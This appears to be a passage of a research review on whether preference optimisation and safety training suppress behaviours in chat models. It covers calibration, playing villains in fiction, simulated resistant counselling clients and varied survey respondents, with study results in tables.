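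If clinicians score answers differently from the original raters, the raters may have made mistakes or the clinicians may want something else. To find out which, the researcher can tell the original raters which answers proved wrong and ask them to choose again. If they switch to the hedged answer, they had the same aim as the clinicians but lacked the knowledge, so the reward was faulty. If they still prefer the plain answer, the hospital has a different standard.

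Where neither matters and raters prefer the hedged answer everywhere, the ratings are sound. If the chatbot still sounds too certain, either a later step went wrong, such as fitting the reward model, or training left the behaviour to chance.

For warmth, the researcher would pair a kind answer with a plain one that has the same content. Patients would replace the clinicians, because patients can say whether a reply comforted them.

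Existing studies fill in parts of this table. Adding a Brier term to the reward greatly improved calibration on the same questions, so the scorer clearly matters for uncertainty, though neither reward came from human raters. Prompts matter too. The AllenAI reward model usually gave higher scores to hedged wrong answers on one set of factual questions, but not in mathematics. For warmth, research on emotional support suggests that changing the prompts is enough, but Chatbot Arena votes on life advice suggest otherwise. The faulty-objective view therefore has the better evidence for uncertainty, while for warmth a shift in inputs is more plausible but less well established.

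These comparisons cover only ratings. To see the effect on a chatbot, the researcher would have to train four copies of one model, each on the judgements from a different column, and test them all on new patients' messages.

### Playing villains

Tasks that need behaviour an assistant should normally avoid are a harder test of what training has suppressed. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether chat models can play villains. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and told each model that it was an expert actor continuing a scene. A language model then listed every departure from the character's personality and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score starts at 5 and loses half a point for each point of severity, with a small extra penalty for the worst departure and a small bonus for each turn of dialogue.

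| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. The models had particular trouble playing scheming villains. In one scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote shouting and threats where the scene needed a battle of wits, while GLM-4.6, the best villain in the study, kept the exchange subtle. Models seem better at showing open anger than deceit, and honesty is one of the traits developers train for.

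Several results fit the safety explanation poorly. Most of the decline comes between flawed heroes and egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious, and scores fall only another 0.09 points from egoists to villains. If training against harmful content were the main cause, the largest drop should come at the villains. Loyal villains had a larger average penalty (3.74) than cruel ones (3.33), though only 23 villains were loyal. Yi and colleagues also argue that models with strong safety training are affected most, citing the Claude models, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 got the lowest villain scores. The study covers only released chat models, so it can't show which stage of training caused the decline.

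In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five models act out three-character scenes. Every model scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in scenes with mostly immoral characters. They then compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with a version that had also gone through preference optimisation, using GPT-4o as the judge.

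| Score | Moral: SFT, then preference optimisation | Immoral: SFT, then preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 10.8, 13.5 | 6.0, 6.3 |
| Fidelity to the character | 15.9, 16.7 | 13.4, 7.0 |
| Quality of the story | 32.5, 46.1 | 26.7, 40.0 |
| Average | 19.7, 25.4 | 15.4, 17.8 |

Preference optimisation raised the average story score for both moral and immoral characters. But fidelity to immoral characters fell by almost half, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed that drop.

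This is the best evidence that preference optimisation suppresses villainy. Safety training could still be the cause, because developers often do it through preference comparisons in which the harmless answer wins. Separating the two would take a pair of models trained on the same preferences, one without the comparisons about safety. Until someone runs that test, preference optimisation is the better-supported cause, and the safety comparisons within it are a plausible but unproven contributor.

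The ability to play villains seems to be at least partly dormant. Jun and colleagues narrowed the gap without any training, by changing how the model picks words to give more weight to the suppressed parts of a character's profile. The prompt also tells the model which character to play, so a sensible rater could reward a convincing liar here and an honest assistant elsewhere. If raters rarely saw such scenes, the model struggles with villains because its inputs in deployment differ from those in training, but if they saw them and still chose the nicer character, the reward was faulty for this task.

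### Simulating difficult clients

Trainee counsellors can practise on a chatbot that plays the client, but only if the client is sometimes difficult. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), students and professionals found a simulated patient realistic and useful but wanted it to show more resistance and ambivalence. The paper links this lack of resistance and ambivalence to the agreeableness that RLHF tends to produce, though it doesn't compare the model with one trained differently.

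Instructions can make a simulated patient resist advice. More than 90 novices took part in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), which used patients designed to do this. Participants consistently noticed the resistance, and some found it discouraging. Making the patient resist at the right moments is harder. *PatientAct* (2026) criticises an earlier method in which a client labelled "resistant" resists whether the therapist is kind or dismissive. A trainee who practised on such a client couldn't learn which of her remarks had caused the resistance.

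Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, measured the timing of simulated clients' resistance in counselling. They started from 1,849 real counselling sessions in Chinese and had DeepSeek-V3.2, a chat model, rewrite clients' replies to show resistance at points where the counsellor had touched on something painful. Counsellors checked the labels. The researchers then produced ResistClient by training Qwen3-8B on the rewritten sessions, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning on experts' scores for its reasoning and replies. The F1 score below is high only if a simulated client resists at the right moments and cooperates at the others.

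| Simulated client | F1 score | How often it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 41.7 | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 55.1 | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 61.0 | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 68.3 | 39.4% |
| ResistClient | 74.4 | 38.0% |

The prompted Qwen3-8B resisted more often than ResistClient and still had the lowest score in the table, so its problem was when it resisted. DeepSeek-V3.2 had written the resistant replies itself, given the whole session and a theory of resistance, but it matched them poorly when it played the client turn by turn. It can evidently write a difficult client but is less good at timing the resistance during a conversation.

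ResistClient had an advantage in this test because the test profiles came from the same dataset as its training data. A separate comparison used complete sessions with a chatbot as the counsellor. Clients prompted with only a profile cooperated in 87.9% of their replies, compared with 60.8% for ResistClient. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) specifies a client's motivation, beliefs and receptivity, and its clients cooperated in 62.3% of their replies when receptivity was set low. Without ResistClient's training, these clients were almost as difficult, but expert counsellors rated them less realistic (2.01 out of 3, against 2.39 for ResistClient).

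Simulated users of ordinary software have a similar problem. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistants playing users are too cooperative, which makes the assistant under test look better than it is. It proposes training a model to play the user instead. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing behaviour inside a tuned model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the average difference in its activations as a "user" direction. They then shifted its activations along that direction while it read 735 real conversations and predicted, turn by turn, whether the user would give up.

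With the strongest push, the model predicted giving up in 67% of conversations, up from 48% without it. But it picked the exact turn in 4.4% of conversations either way, and a gentler push raised this to 5.9% at best. The tendency to quit was present in the model and easy to amplify, but doing so hardly improved the timing.

On the elicitation view, there is no mismatch if a simulated client resists when told to. But resistance at the wrong moment is close to useless for a trainee, so recovery should be judged by whether the behaviour returns at the right moments. By that standard, prompting has recovered only part of it. None of these studies compares a client simulator before and after preference optimisation, so the common claim that RLHF made simulated clients agreeable is plausible but untested.

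### Simulating varied survey respondents

Researchers also use language models to predict how a population would answer a survey, which requires answers as varied as people's. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models. The score compares the model's spread of answers, $Q$, with the human spread, $P$, and an even spread, $U$:

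$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Total variation distance (TVD) is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 50/50 and the model predicts 95/5, the TVD is 0.45. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than a uniform distribution scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8.

Across 13 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, fine-tuning improved simulations of people's answers by as much as 40 points where people nearly agreed. The benefit disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. Where opinion was more evenly divided, the base model usually simulated people better.

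Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, which weakens the comparison. The tuned models did much worse when judged by their own token probabilities, often scoring far below zero, so the result depends partly on how the probabilities were obtained.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested both kinds of model on both tasks, using 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. In one task, the model answered in free text as an individual respondent, many times. In the other, it stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average TVD from the real answers, so lower is better.

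| Model | Answering as respondents: base, tuned | Stating percentages: base, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263, 0.458 | 0.236, 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248, 0.372 | 0.278, 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274, 0.427 | 0.223, 0.185 |

The tuned models still had information about how opinions vary, and two of the three stated it better than their base models did. But their answers didn't reproduce that variation, even at a temperature of 1.5, and they exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twofold. Survey researchers can easily get round this by asking a model for the percentages and drawing answers from them at random. That method doesn't work for conversation, because nobody can list every possible reply with its percentage.

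Grief-Albert and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which stage of training narrows the answers. The SimBench scores for successive versions of OLMo 2 provide some evidence about this.

| OLMo 2 | Base | SFT | DPO | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The score fell at SFT in all three model sizes, but the elicitation method also changed at that step. The method stayed the same from SFT to DPO, and DPO raised the score of the two larger models and lowered that of the smallest. Because this is an overall score, better instruction-following could hide a loss of variety. Still, these results do not support the idea that preference optimisation is the main reason tuned models simulate populations badly.

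Safety training may explain some of the failures. Even the best models often did worse than a guess spread evenly across the answers on questions about Machiavellian attitudes and belief in conspiracies, which developers discourage. But they did just as badly at predicting how funny people would find jokes, which safety training is less likely to explain.

The choice of scorer can also hide the problem. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested models on the World Values Survey, including some fine-tuned on it. On one question, GPT-4o and a fine-tuned Tulu 3 gave every simulated person the same answer, although real people's answers varied substantially. Both matched 79% of respondents, the highest accuracy on that question. With the same prompts, these models would rank first if scored on accuracy but last if scored on variety.
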